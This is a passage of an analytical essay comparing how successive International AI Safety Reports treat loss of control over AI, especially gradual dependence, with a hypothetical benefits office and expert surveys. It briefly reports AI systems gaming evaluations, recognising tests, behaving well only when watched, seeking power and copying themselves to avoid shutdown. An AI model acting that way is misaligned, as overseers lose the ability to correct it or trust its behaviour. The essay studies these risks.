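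That judgement applies to January 2025. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the 2026 edition still found that agents could not act autonomously for long enough to make loss of control real. But the time they could act autonomously was growing rapidly, and models had become better at finding loopholes in evaluations and recognising tests.

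An AI system might use such capabilities because somebody, like the engineer at the benefits office, told it to. It might also be misaligned, acting against what both its developers and its users intended. The report discusses two main causes of misalignment. In goal misspecification, the feedback people give during training rewards the wrong thing, as it did in the study by Wen and colleagues. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is right but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. For example, researchers rewarded an AI for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place at first, so the AI learned to go to that place and still went there after the researchers moved the coin.

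The coin mistake was easy to spot, but some misalignment might stay hidden. A dog told off for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off only while its owner is home. Likewise, an AI that could tell when people were watching might learn to behave well only then. In January 2025, there was little evidence about how likely this was.

Neither part of the test would detect the problem in the office whose staff forgot how to assess claims. The manager there stopped checking the AI because it was accurate and cheap, and it did not need to evade anyone. A developer could test the system for all ten capabilities and correctly find no dangerous level of any of them, even as the last experienced caseworker was leaving. Competition leads companies and governments to delegate too much in the report's paragraph on passive loss of control, while in this part it may lead them to accept larger risks and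 do too little safety work.

The key points at the head of the section reflect this focus on active loss. Unlike those of the interim report, they do not mention delegation. They present the two parts of the test as requirements for "commonly discussed" scenarios but do not describe any others. The list of eight key definitions that follows includes goal misgeneralisation but not passive loss of control. A reader who skimmed the section would therefore have been more likely to learn about delegation from the 2024 edition, although the 2025 edition explains it more clearly.

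The full report goes further than the interim report on consequences. The possible outcomes now include the marginalisation of humanity as well as its extinction, and marginalisation is much closer to the dependent society that Hendrycks and colleagues described. But the report says that researchers have laid out the pathways from either active or passive loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It cites the papers by Kasirzadeh and by Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, on these pathways.

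Near the end of the section, the report calls for work to fill the main gaps in the evidence: more studies of what AI systems can do, clearer analysis of which capabilities would be dangerous, more observations of misalignment, and better mathematical models. It adds in one sentence that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study", but does not specify what kind of study would help. For the benefits office, a study could be as simple as switching off the AI for a day each year and measuring how many claims the staff could assess correctly.

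The lack of research on passive loss is weak evidence about how likely it is, but it affects what later researchers can review. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes both types and then limits itself to unintentional active loss, in particular to AI that seeks power. It justifies this focus by severity, since people would find it harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that merely behaves unpredictably. This is plausible, but it leaves out predictable systems that people can no longer do without. For example, the benefits office could predict exactly what its AI would do next month and still have nobody who could do the work instead.

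## Slow societal harms in the systemic risk chapters of both reports

The 2025 report covers passive loss of control in a single paragraph. Both editions give far more space to the social changes that could lead to it, but they discuss those changes in the six chapters on systemic risks and classify loss of control as a malfunction.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

The *International AI Safety Report* defines systemic risks in a note as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". It adds that the European Union's AI Act instead uses the phrase to refer to general-purpose AI models that have a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as the computing power used to train them and their number of users. The interim report has the same six chapters but no such note.

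The Act applies the term "systemic risk" to particular models, so a regulator can ask whether a given model qualifies. As the reports use the term, a risk can be systemic even if no single model is remarkable. For example, if forty cities buy benefits software from forty small suppliers and then let their caseworkers go, the country ends up with nobody who can work out a claim by hand, even if none of the models is especially large or popular. The reports' meaning therefore suits passive loss of control rather well, because that danger comes from how widely people deploy AI and how much they hand over to it.

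### Jobs and wages

Both editions estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent in emerging ones. The share is higher in advanced economies because more people there do cognitive work. A job counts as affected whether AI takes over much of it or helps the worker do it better, so these are not estimates of job losses.

According to the interim report, some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, as happened after earlier waves of automation. More than 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. Even so, people may be out of work while they retrain or move. Other economists think it plausible or even likely that AI will remove jobs faster than new ones appear.

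The most extreme possibility is that AI does virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people can. The little economic research that the interim report found on this indicated that wages could collapse across many sectors. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), modelled how this might happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. In the model, human work consists of tasks that differ in complexity, and automation spreads to increasingly complex ones. Wages rise at first because automation makes the economy more productive, then fall once it displaces too much human labour. If there is an upper limit to how complex tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. Even without a limit, wages eventually collapse if too few very complex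 tasks are left for people.

The timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, later a senior adviser to the 2025 report, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, full automation arrives within 20 years, and wages grow for a while before they collapse. In their aggressive scenario, it arrives within five years, and wages start to collapse in year 3, according to a summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). The simulations assume these timelines and work out what would follow, so they are not evidence that full automation will happen that soon.

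Korinek and Suh also found that slowing automation could benefit workers significantly, but that the economy would give up a growing share of its output, making the delay more expensive every year. The UK government similarly argued in its 2023 paper that restoring human control costs more as the economy comes to depend on AI.

The interim report adds that economists consider scenarios with a dramatic fall in the demand for labour "relatively fringe", but it cites no source for this. The labour chapter of the 2025 report omits that remark. It says that some researchers believe sufficiently capable AI could largely eliminate the availability of work, and it calls these claims "controversial". Its key points go further than the interim report's by including a future in which AI outperforms people at many complex tasks, which would probably have profound effects on the labour market. However,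 the chapter refers to falling wages, not to a collapse. The 2025 wording gives the extreme scenarios more standing without calling them likely, because "controversial" implies only that people disagree about a view, while "fringe" implies that few economists take it seriously.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is a bad sign for people starting their careers, but it is far from the general collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

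Employment figures may be a poor measure of how much work people have handed over to AI. In one set of figures in the 2025 report, 27 percent of firms that used AI said it had replaced tasks their workers used to do. Only 5 percent reported any change in employment because of AI, and more than half of those changes were increases. A firm can evidently keep all its staff and still give some of their tasks to AI. At the benefits office, the manager dropped the reviews while the experienced caseworkers were still employed, so the change would not have appeared in job statistics.

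The same chapter cites a study in which ChatGPT improved some of workers' abilities, but the workers mostly did not retain the skills and knowledge once they lost access to it. This suggests that people who work with AI may not learn to do the work themselves, which is different from forgetting what they already knew. Either would make it harder for them to check the AI or do without it. The labour chapter treats this as an emerging question about workers' skills, and the paragraph on passive loss of control does not mention it.

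### When everyone relies on the same few systems

The chapters on market concentration come closer to describing a society that cannot do without its AI. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A large company can spread that cost over many customers and use their data to train its next model. Smaller companies struggle to catch up, and those that grow often become acquisition targets. According to the 2025 report, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control 67 percent of cloud computing services, which other companies need to train and run AI.

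Organisations that depend on the same AI supplier are more likely to lose their AI at the same time. Suppose three hospitals use three unrelated AI systems, and each system fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three hospitals lose their AI on the same day about once in a million days. If the hospitals instead share one equally reliable system, they all lose it on one day in a hundred. Each hospital may have made a sensible choice, but none of them can send patients to another when the shared system fails.

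Both editions give examples of how this could happen. Attackers could flood a popular AI service with requests and bring down the public infrastructure that relies on it. A security flaw in a dominant model could expose banks and government agencies at the same time. A biased model could repeat its bias in every sector that uses it.

The interim report gives an example of harm that does not require any fault in the AI. If several banks rely on the same model, they may make similar decisions at the same time and destabilise the market. For instance, the model might advise each bank to sell a certain bond. That could be good advice for any one bank, but if they all follow it, the price falls.

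Failures like these are sudden and easy to notice, although the dependence behind them builds up over years. If the AI at the benefits office stopped working for a week, the city would soon discover that nobody could work out a claim without it, but the city gets no such warning while the system keeps running.

The 2025 report suggests that technical standards, audits and reporting requirements could make individual models less likely to fail. This would reduce outages, but people would still depend on the models and would have fewer chances to notice how much. Keeping some trained staff would address the dependence more directly. Researchers have no established method for predicting how a shared failure would spread between sectors, so it is uncertain how bad one could get.

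The chapters also discuss power. The interim report warns that general-purpose AI could centralise decision-making in a few companies more than ever before. The 2025 edition drops "than ever before" but still expects a few companies to dominate decisions about AI development and deployment. Both editions say that a single model could influence decisions across many organisations, and that companies or governments could use AI for manipulation and control.

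A company that does this deliberately is still in control of its AI. But both editions add that a model's influence might be subtle or inadvertent. If thousands of organisations take advice from one model, their decisions could all drift in a direction that nobody at the company chose or noticed. This is much closer to passive loss of control, though the chapters do not make the connection.

### Competition, slow regulation and unclear liability

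Besides the risks themselves, the interim report lists cross-cutting risk factors, which are conditions that make several risks more likely or more harmful. Four of them are societal:

- Developers compete to release products quickly and may have little incentive to invest in reducing risks.
- Regulation and enforcement can struggle to keep pace with the technology.
- AI systems are opaque, which makes it hard to establish who is legally liable for harm.
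- It is very difficult to track how people train, deploy and use AI.

Competition is intense partly because a leading model is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer. The 2025 report gives estimates of 40 million dollars for training GPT-4 and only a few cents for answering a single query. Whoever has the best model can therefore quickly take a large share of the market, and a developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose that share. According to the interim report, similar competition could arise between countries if they try to attract AI companies with weak rules.

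The 2025 counterpart, section 3.2.2, is in the part on risk management and calls these conditions "societal challenges". It keeps competition, slow regulation and unclear liability, and it covers tracking under liability. It omits the passage about countries offering weak rules.

Its new fourth challenge is that some companies could become too important to fail. If hospitals and banks depend on one company's AI, a government may feel it has to rescue that company. The company may take larger risks because it expects a rescue, although the evidence on whether companies behave this way is mixed. This matters for slow loss of control because dependence could weaken a government's position well before anything fails, by making it hard to threaten a supplier with a shutdown that would also close hospitals.

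The 2025 report also draws on economic theory to explain why companies may spend too little on safety when harm comes long after the decision that caused it. Slow harms are an extreme case, since a company deciding whether to delay a product by a month has little reason to consider skills that its customers' staff might lose over ten years. Direct studies of how much AI companies invest in safety were lacking, so the report relies on theory and on other industries, such as early commercial airlines, which sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive. It also mentions that companies have a reason to be careful, because a risky product could damage their reputation. That reason is weaker for slow harms, because customers may never connect their loss of skills with the product.

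Section 3.2.2 is about competition between AI developers, but better testing by developers would not have helped the benefits office, whose budget fell because a neighbouring city had automated. The labour chapter covers this kind of pressure. According to that chapter, AI agents could carry out whole sequences of tasks more cheaply than systems that need human oversight, which would give businesses in competitive markets more reason to adopt them.

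Unclear liability could also weaken oversight. Both editions explain that the law holds people and companies accountable, not the technology, and that many critical areas require human involvement for this reason. But an official has less reason to read a decision before approving it if nobody can trace the resulting harm back to her. According to the 2025 report, more autonomous AI makes harm even harder to trace, because fewer of its actions follow directly from human instructions.

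### From losing work to losing influence

These chapters describe how people might lose jobs, income and skills while a few companies and countries gain power. The interim report's six systemic risk chapters and the 2025 report's chapters on labour, the AI divide and market concentration do not argue that people who lose their economic role also lose influence over AI. Nor does this argument appear in either report's section on loss of control, the interim report's list of societal risk factors or the 2025 report's list of societal challenges.

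Some passages come close to describing gradual loss of control. Both editions note that workers' share of global income fell by roughly six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, and that automation could reduce it further and benefit the owners of capital. But the concern there is income inequality, not who decides what AI does. The 2025 report also discusses software that assigns tasks to workers, monitors them and can influence whether they keep their jobs. It warns that better AI could further reduce workers' autonomy, but this applies to people who are still employed.

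The chapters on the AI divide discuss influence. The interim report mentions concerns that AI systems used around the world mainly reflect the values and goals of large Western companies. The 2025 report describes a risk that poorer countries will become dependent on the few countries that develop AI, and notes that their policymakers will have to consider how this affects their autonomy. The main cause is that these countries cannot afford the computing power, so they could lose influence even if none of their workers lost a job.

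The interim report notes that even if AI could do nearly all knowledge work, some demand for human workers might remain for "ethical or control-related reasons". People might keep some jobs, that is, because society wants a human in charge. The report does not discuss what would happen to control if those jobs went too.

Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* argues that workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them, but the interim report cites it only for points about automation and productivity.

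The missing argument starts from the fact that people have influence partly because others need them. The caseworkers at the benefits office could have gone on strike over an unfair rule, and the city would have had to listen because payments would have stopped. Governments also need taxes on wages, and companies need customers with money to spend. Once AI does most of the work, strikes no longer stop it. If governments and companies can also get their money elsewhere, they have less reason to do what ordinary people want, including when people want less AI. People could then be unable to reverse the handover even if most wanted to.

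Under the 2025 definition, this would become loss of control only if the owners and officials who kept their power also lost control of the AI, perhaps because they depended on it or because competition left them no choice.

The argument is also open to serious objections. A government could tax companies' profits and pay everyone an income. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet politicians pay attention to them because they vote. But today's workers have reason to protect pensions because they expect to be pensioners one day. People whom AI had permanently replaced might not have such allies.

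Timing is another problem, because wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario grow for years before they collapse. If people's influence depended on their economic role, they would have the most power to change course while their wages were still rising, and much less once falling wages gave them a reason to use it.

Because the argument is missing, the 2025 report's labour chapter treats the policy problem mainly as protecting workers and sharing the benefits of AI. Those measures would help people who lose their jobs, but they would not preserve anyone's ability to oversee AI. For example, the city could pay every former caseworker a full salary for life and still have nobody able to check a claim.

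## How the two reports recorded expert disagreement about likelihood

Both reports describe a three-way split among experts over how likely people are to lose control of AI, and neither gives a numerical probability. According to the key points of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, some experts believe that loss of control is implausible, others believe it is likely, and the rest place it among "low-likelihood risks" that deserve consideration because of their severity. The 2025 report repeats this split but replaces "low-likelihood" with "modest-likelihood" and, in some places, limits the question to "the next several years".

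### Five versions of the statement

The wording also varies within each edition:

| Passage | Kind of loss of control | Period | Views recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, executive summary | any | none given | experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent |
| May 2024, key points | any | none given | implausible, likely, or low-likelihood but severe |
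| January 2025, executive summary | any | next several years | implausible, likely, or modest-likelihood but severe |
| January 2025, key points | any | none given | implausible, likely, or modest-likelihood but severe |
| January 2025, main text | active | next several years | implausible, likely, or modest-likelihood but severe |

The change from "low" to "modest" is hard to interpret. An expert who sees a low chance that people will ever lose control can't consistently see a higher chance that they will lose it within several years. The middle group may therefore have become more worried between the two editions, but the writers may have had different people in mind in 2025 or preferred another word. The section on loss of control does not explain the change.

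The two safety reports did not attach numerical ranges to likelihood words, so one expert's "modest" could mean a 2 percent chance and another's could mean 30 percent. Ranges would have removed this ambiguity. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used them in part of their survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where "unlikely" meant a 10 to 40 percent chance and "even chance" meant 40 to 60 percent.

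The reports also don't give the number of experts who hold each view. "Some" could mean that a third of the experts hold each view, or that two find loss of control likely and ninety find it implausible. It is unclear whether the experts are the reports' contributors or the whole field.

According to the interim report's key points, the disagreement is difficult to resolve because researchers have no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control is, or when AI might become capable enough for it. The main text adds that expert opinion can offer some guidance but "cannot replace research". This is a good reason for the report not to include its own estimate, but a weaker reason for leaving out how many experts held each view, because counting opinions only takes a survey. The writers might reasonably have worried that readers would mistake such a count for a measurement of the risk.

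The 2025 section no longer mentions the missing method. It attributes the disagreement partly to evidence that is hard to interpret and extrapolate, and adds that empirical and mathematical research is "gradually advancing these debates". Nearly all the research it then describes concerns AI that undermines human control. Passive scenarios had received little study, so the debate about them was probably not advancing much.

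The two editions also differ in how they treat a statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers, that called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. The interim report points out that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control, while the 2025 edition says loss of control was "among the concerns" that led people to sign. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the signatures how likely the signatories thought loss of control was, or whether they had passive loss in mind at all.

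### What the executive summary dropped

According to the main text of the 2025 report, experts disagree about how likely active loss of control is in the next several years, but agree that the AI systems of the time could not create any meaningful risk of it. The executive summary omits the word "active" from both statements. It defines the risk as AI operating outside anyone's control, which includes passive loss, and then reports a broad consensus that current AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk". Someone who read only the summary could conclude that experts had considered passive loss and found no cause for concern yet, but the main text records no such judgement.

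The missing word matters because the AI at the benefits office needed none of the capabilities that experts found lacking. Even if experts agree that a system can't outwit its auditors, there may be no one left at the office who can work out a claim.

The sentence in the summary might still be true. Passive loss of control also requires AI that people are willing to rely on, and in January 2025 general-purpose AI was unreliable at long tasks on computers. A sensible city would have hesitated to hand a whole department over to it. If asked, experts might well have agreed that no country was close to losing control in this way. However, organisations sometimes keep flawed systems because they are cheap, as the UK government noted in 2023.

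The limit of several years also suits active loss much better than passive loss. According to the 2025 report, if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will become capable of undermining human control within that time, but this is unlikely if progress is slower. Much of the disagreement about active loss in the near future is therefore about the speed of progress. A slow handover depends less on that speed. At the benefits office, the handover took ten years, and the AI was good enough at the start. Somebody very worried about such handovers could agree that none would be complete within several years.

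### One expert in several camps

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1 percent chance of active loss of control within five years and a 15 percent chance of passive loss of control by 2100. She thinks passive loss within five years is practically impossible.

Her place in the 2025 report depends on the page:

- **The main text** covers only active loss in the next several years, so only her 1 percent counts. She probably belongs with those who find loss of control implausible.
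- **The executive summary** covers both kinds but has the same time limit. She is again at about 1 percent.
- **The key points** have no time limit and do not specify the kind. Her estimate is now at least 15 percent, which sounds like a modest likelihood.

Under the 2024 key points, which also have no time limit, she would probably be in the "low-likelihood" group. This assumes that the passive loss she has in mind involves AI agents that society can no longer constrain, as the 2024 definition requires.

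Even the invented expert's place in the main text is uncertain, because people disagree about what counts as a small risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a forecaster from a group of sceptics who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If the invented expert agreed, she might describe her 1 percent as "modest-likelihood".

Suppose she has a colleague who also gives 1 percent to active loss within five years but thinks passive loss will never happen. The main text would record both views in the same way, although the two would probably want different policies. Testing AI systems for deception and self-copying might be enough for him, but she would also want benefits offices to keep some people who can work out a claim.

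If all 96 contributors to the 2025 report shared her view, its main text could truthfully say that experts considered active loss implausible in the next several years. But readers would not learn that they all saw roughly a one in seven chance of passive loss by the end of the century. To record her full view, someone would have to ask her separately how likely each kind of loss is by a specified date.

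### AI researchers' estimates in 2023

Grace and colleagues published a survey with numbers on expert opinion in January 2024, four months before the interim report. In October 2023 they had written to people who had published in the previous year in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the roughly 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 responded (15 percent).

Some questions asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues wrote three versions and gave each respondent only one of them, chosen at random:

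- The general version asked about future AI advances. The median answer from 1,321 people was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent.
- Another version asked about the same outcomes if they resulted from people's inability to control future advanced AI. The median answer from 661 people was 10 percent, and the mean was 19.4 percent.
- The last version asked about future AI advances within the next 100 years. The median answer from 655 people was 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent.

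The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. On the question about control, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points, which supports the 2025 report's statement that opinion "varies greatly". The survey answers also give some idea of where the middle of opinion lies, which the words "implausible" and "likely" do not.

The version of the question about control received higher estimates, though it should have received lower ones, because any catastrophe that results from people's inability to control advanced AI also results from AI advances. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but researchers in the 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Mentioning control may have raised the estimates by bringing a vivid story to mind. The change of wording doubled the median, so none of these figures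 is precise.

The question about control is the closest to the one in the safety reports, but it is about catastrophe, and both reports say that loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic. A researcher who gave 10 percent to a catastrophe from lost control should therefore give at least 10 percent to loss of control itself. The question also does not separate active from passive loss. Respondents might have pictured an AI that escapes and attacks people, or people who can never take back the decisions they handed over, which could count as permanent disempowerment.

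Two other parts of the survey relate more closely to the distinction. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median rating below 50 percent. They also asked 912 people whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and only 20 percent thought this was more likely than not.

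Decisions that people can't understand are one of the conditions for passive loss in the 2025 report. The researchers in this survey were fairly confident that this condition would hold within five years. They were more doubtful that an AI that seeks power, a typical cause of active loss, would appear within twenty. This comparison is suggestive, but opaque decisions are only part of a handover, and nobody asked the researchers how likely the rest was.

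Grace and colleagues warn against treating the answers as reliable forecasts, since their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. For example, the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance by 2047 that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but reached a 50 percent chance only by 2116 that it could do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI also tended to give higher estimates. Perhaps the arguments had convinced them, or perhaps worried people spend more time on the subject.

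The date by which researchers expected AI that could do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet their median estimates of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 and 10 percent. If researchers had thought that the danger depended mainly on how soon such AI arrived, those estimates should have risen. However, the 2022 estimates come from only about 150 people per question, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

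### A survey with a slow scenario

An online survey in August 2020 did treat slow loss of control as a separate possibility. It went to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. They had to imagine that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was the cause:

- a single hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over the world
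- many AI systems that seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's essay
- AI systems that pursue goals that are easy to measure, so that people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in the first part of the essay
- a war between people that AI makes worse
- deliberate misuse of AI.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and respondents could also give some probability to other scenarios. As a group, researchers who worked on these risks therefore thought the slow scenario about as likely a cause as the sudden takeover. The superintelligence scenario had by then received far more study, and 69 percent of respondents said they thought it less likely than they had when they entered the field.

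Respondents disagreed strongly, although the medians were similar. Almost everyone thought at least one scenario was quite unlikely, but every scenario, including the slow one, had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

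These results don't give the probability of slow loss of control, because respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had happened. Someone who put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10 percent and gave the slow scenario a tenth of that would put its overall chance at 1 percent. The slow scenario is also only partly passive, since the systems in Christiano's account end up working against reform. The survey is now dated, since it took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and it reached a small group with a professional interest in these risks.

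The 2025 report focuses on active loss of control, but it does not claim that experts find passive scenarios less likely. The 2020 survey does not support that view either.

### Why sceptics and worried experts stay apart

According to the interim report, people often disagree about the risks of future AI because they have different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well that will work. Rosenberg and colleagues studied such disagreement in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people with strongly opposed views for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and argument. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", generalists skilled at predicting events. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended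 these experts.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned expert put it at 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the results don't measure how common either view is. They do show how large a gap the phrase "experts disagree" can describe, since the concerned group's final estimate was more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'.

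A long-lasting passive loss of control might not have affected these figures. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. A collapse counted only if the world economy stayed below 1 trillion dollars a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A rich country that could not run its benefits offices without AI would be far from either threshold, so a participant could have been certain that the whole world would end up like that and still have answered 0 percent.

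Another question in the project fits passive loss better. Participants estimated when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The question covered both AI taking this power and people handing it over, whether or not participants thought the result would be bad. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned experts and 2450 among the sceptics. The typical sceptic, who saw almost no chance of a catastrophe by 2100, still expected AI to displace people eventually.

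The gap between the groups' forecasts also narrowed when the organisers asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. The median concerned expert gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30 percent. Since the period and the list of harms changed together, it is hard to tell which did more to narrow the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that a short time limit, like the one in the 2025 report, can hide concerns about the longer term.

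Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to different expectations about how long AI will take to far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The interim report also cites the speed of progress and society's response in explaining the disagreement. The questions about extinction have little bearing on a handover to AI that never harms anyone deliberately.

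The group also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an independent testing organisation would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even that was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. It is also a test for active loss, and a negative result would not show how much people had delegated to AI. Near-term economic effects, where growing dependence on AI might first become visible, did little to separate the two sides. That makes sense when the question is about extinction or collapse, but those effects could still matter for passive loss.

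*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, adds that people within each group also disagreed about which dangers were most likely. It leaves the importance of these different stories to future research. For passive loss, the sceptics' reasons might matter more than their probability estimates. They tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made them doubt that humanity could quickly go extinct. Slow change would give people more time to notice and reverse a handover, but it would not make the handover itself any less likely. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. That objection applies to passive loss, because the path from a manager who stops checking claims to a society that can't take back control of its decisions has many steps, and each could fail.

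## October 2025 onwards: later editions, laws and research papers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the next full edition of the safety report, kept the term "passive loss of control" but moved it from the main text to a footnote and the glossary. The report limits its section on loss of control to active scenarios and refers readers to a new chapter on human autonomy for anything similar to the passive kind.

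Two shorter updates came out between the editions. The First Key Update of October 2025 covered AI's progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, along with biological risks, cyberattacks and the difficulty of overseeing more advanced models. In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, described how developers were trying to make AI safer. They were adopting defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards back each other up. If training fails to make a model refuse a dangerous request, a filter in the product may still block the answer, and monitoring after release may catch what the filter missed. The last layer is society's ability to resist harm, recover from it and adapt, which *Second Key Update* left for the 2026 edition.

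The technical layers are meant to prevent misuse and malfunctions. Nobody misuses the AI at the benefits office, and catching its occasional mistakes would not stop the caseworkers from retiring. Only the last layer could help there, for example if the country kept a reserve of people who can work out a claim. The 2026 report's chapter on resilience suggests that AI could strengthen government when human capacity is overwhelmed and let it work at unprecedented scale and speed. That might save lives after an earthquake, but it could also reduce resilience, because an office that comes to depend on AI has less reason to pay for staff who could take over if the AI failed.

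### A new test for losing control

In its section on loss of control, the 2026 report uses the term for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 instead used it for scenarios in which people had no clear path to regaining control.

The new wording suits passive loss of control better, because the obstacle there is usually the harm that regaining control would cause. Everyone at the benefits office knows how to switch the AI off, but doing so would leave 60,000 households without rent money. The new wording also settles a question that the 2025 definition left open. In the best ending of Critch and Russell's production web story, people shut down the automated companies and then endure decades of deprivation. They had a clear path to regaining control, but it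 brought such severe hardship that they had lost control by the 2026 test.

The glossary of the same edition keeps the old wording, however, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose a complete paper manual for working out claims is in the ministry's basement, but nobody remembers it. Regaining control would take fairly little effort, but nobody can see how to do it. The glossary would count this as loss of control and the main section would not. The main section would count the situation of the production web's survivors as loss of control, but the glossary would not.

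The definition of "control" changed too. In 2025 it included the ability to oversee an AI system. The 2026 glossary defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it, and does not mention oversight. The woman with the honest bookkeeper can still halt him by dismissing him. But if she no longer understands her accounts, she can't tell whether he is doing what she wants, so it is less certain that she can influence him in a desired way. Oversight may therefore still matter implicitly under the new definition.

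The 2026 report's glossary describes passive loss of control as a scenario in which "the broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control through over-reliance" on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. The 2025 report had explained how this might happen, with decisions too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check. The 2026 entry omits that explanation and adds the condition that adoption be broad. Passive loss of control would therefore not include a single benefits office that depended entirely on AI, but would include the same dependence in offices across a country. This distinction is sensible because a single office could borrow caseworkers from another.

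"Over-reliance" is a less suitable term because it usually means trusting something more than it deserves, as when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from a computer. The AI at the benefits office made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, so the manager had good reason to trust it. If the entry covers only misplaced trust, it leaves out societies that can't do without AI that works well.

The entry also doesn't require the loss to be hard to reverse. If officials across a country stopped checking AI decisions for a month and then started again, that could count as passive loss of control, but it would not meet the glossary's own definition of a loss of control scenario.

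### Likelihood, and what people let AI do

The 2025 report sorted experts into three groups by how likely they thought loss of control was. The key points of the 2026 report describe only two groups, experts who consider the scenarios implausible and experts who consider them likely enough to deserve attention because they could be so severe. The second group could include someone who gives loss of control a 2 percent chance and someone who gives it 90 percent. The key points also give no time frame for these likelihoods.

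The main text describes the disagreement in terms of catastrophe. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others find such outcomes implausible, because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An expert who is sure that AI will never try to escape, but expects most governments to become unable to run without it, would probably be counted among the sceptics even though she expects people to lose control. The sceptics' reasons don't address her worry, because the AI she has in mind needs no special capabilities and shows no dangerous behaviour for monitoring to catch.

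The 2025 report made active loss of control depend on whether AI has dangerous capabilities and whether it uses them. The 2026 edition adds the environment in which people deploy the AI, including how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI that can rent cloud computers has an opportunity to copy itself that a customer service chatbot without that access lacks. According to the 2026 edition, economic incentives, strategic pressures and the hope of a lasting advantage from early adoption affect how people deploy AI.

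Delegation therefore plays much the same part in the 2026 section on loss of control as it did in the 2024 interim report, where it was one of four risk factors. But the interim wording could also apply to well-behaved AI that people can no longer do without. The 2026 report covers that case under human autonomy, and its section on loss of control is about AI that misbehaves.

### From society's control to a person's autonomy

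The 2026 report covers fewer subjects than the editions before it. After consultation, the writers decided to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. Only two chapters on systemic risks remain, one on the labour market and one on human autonomy. The table of contents lists no replacement for the chapter on market concentration, which had come closest to describing a society that depends on a few AI systems.

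In principle, passive loss of control fits the 2026 glossary's definition of systemic risks, which arise from how AI changes "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures" rather than directly from what AI can do. The earlier editions classed all loss of control as a malfunction.

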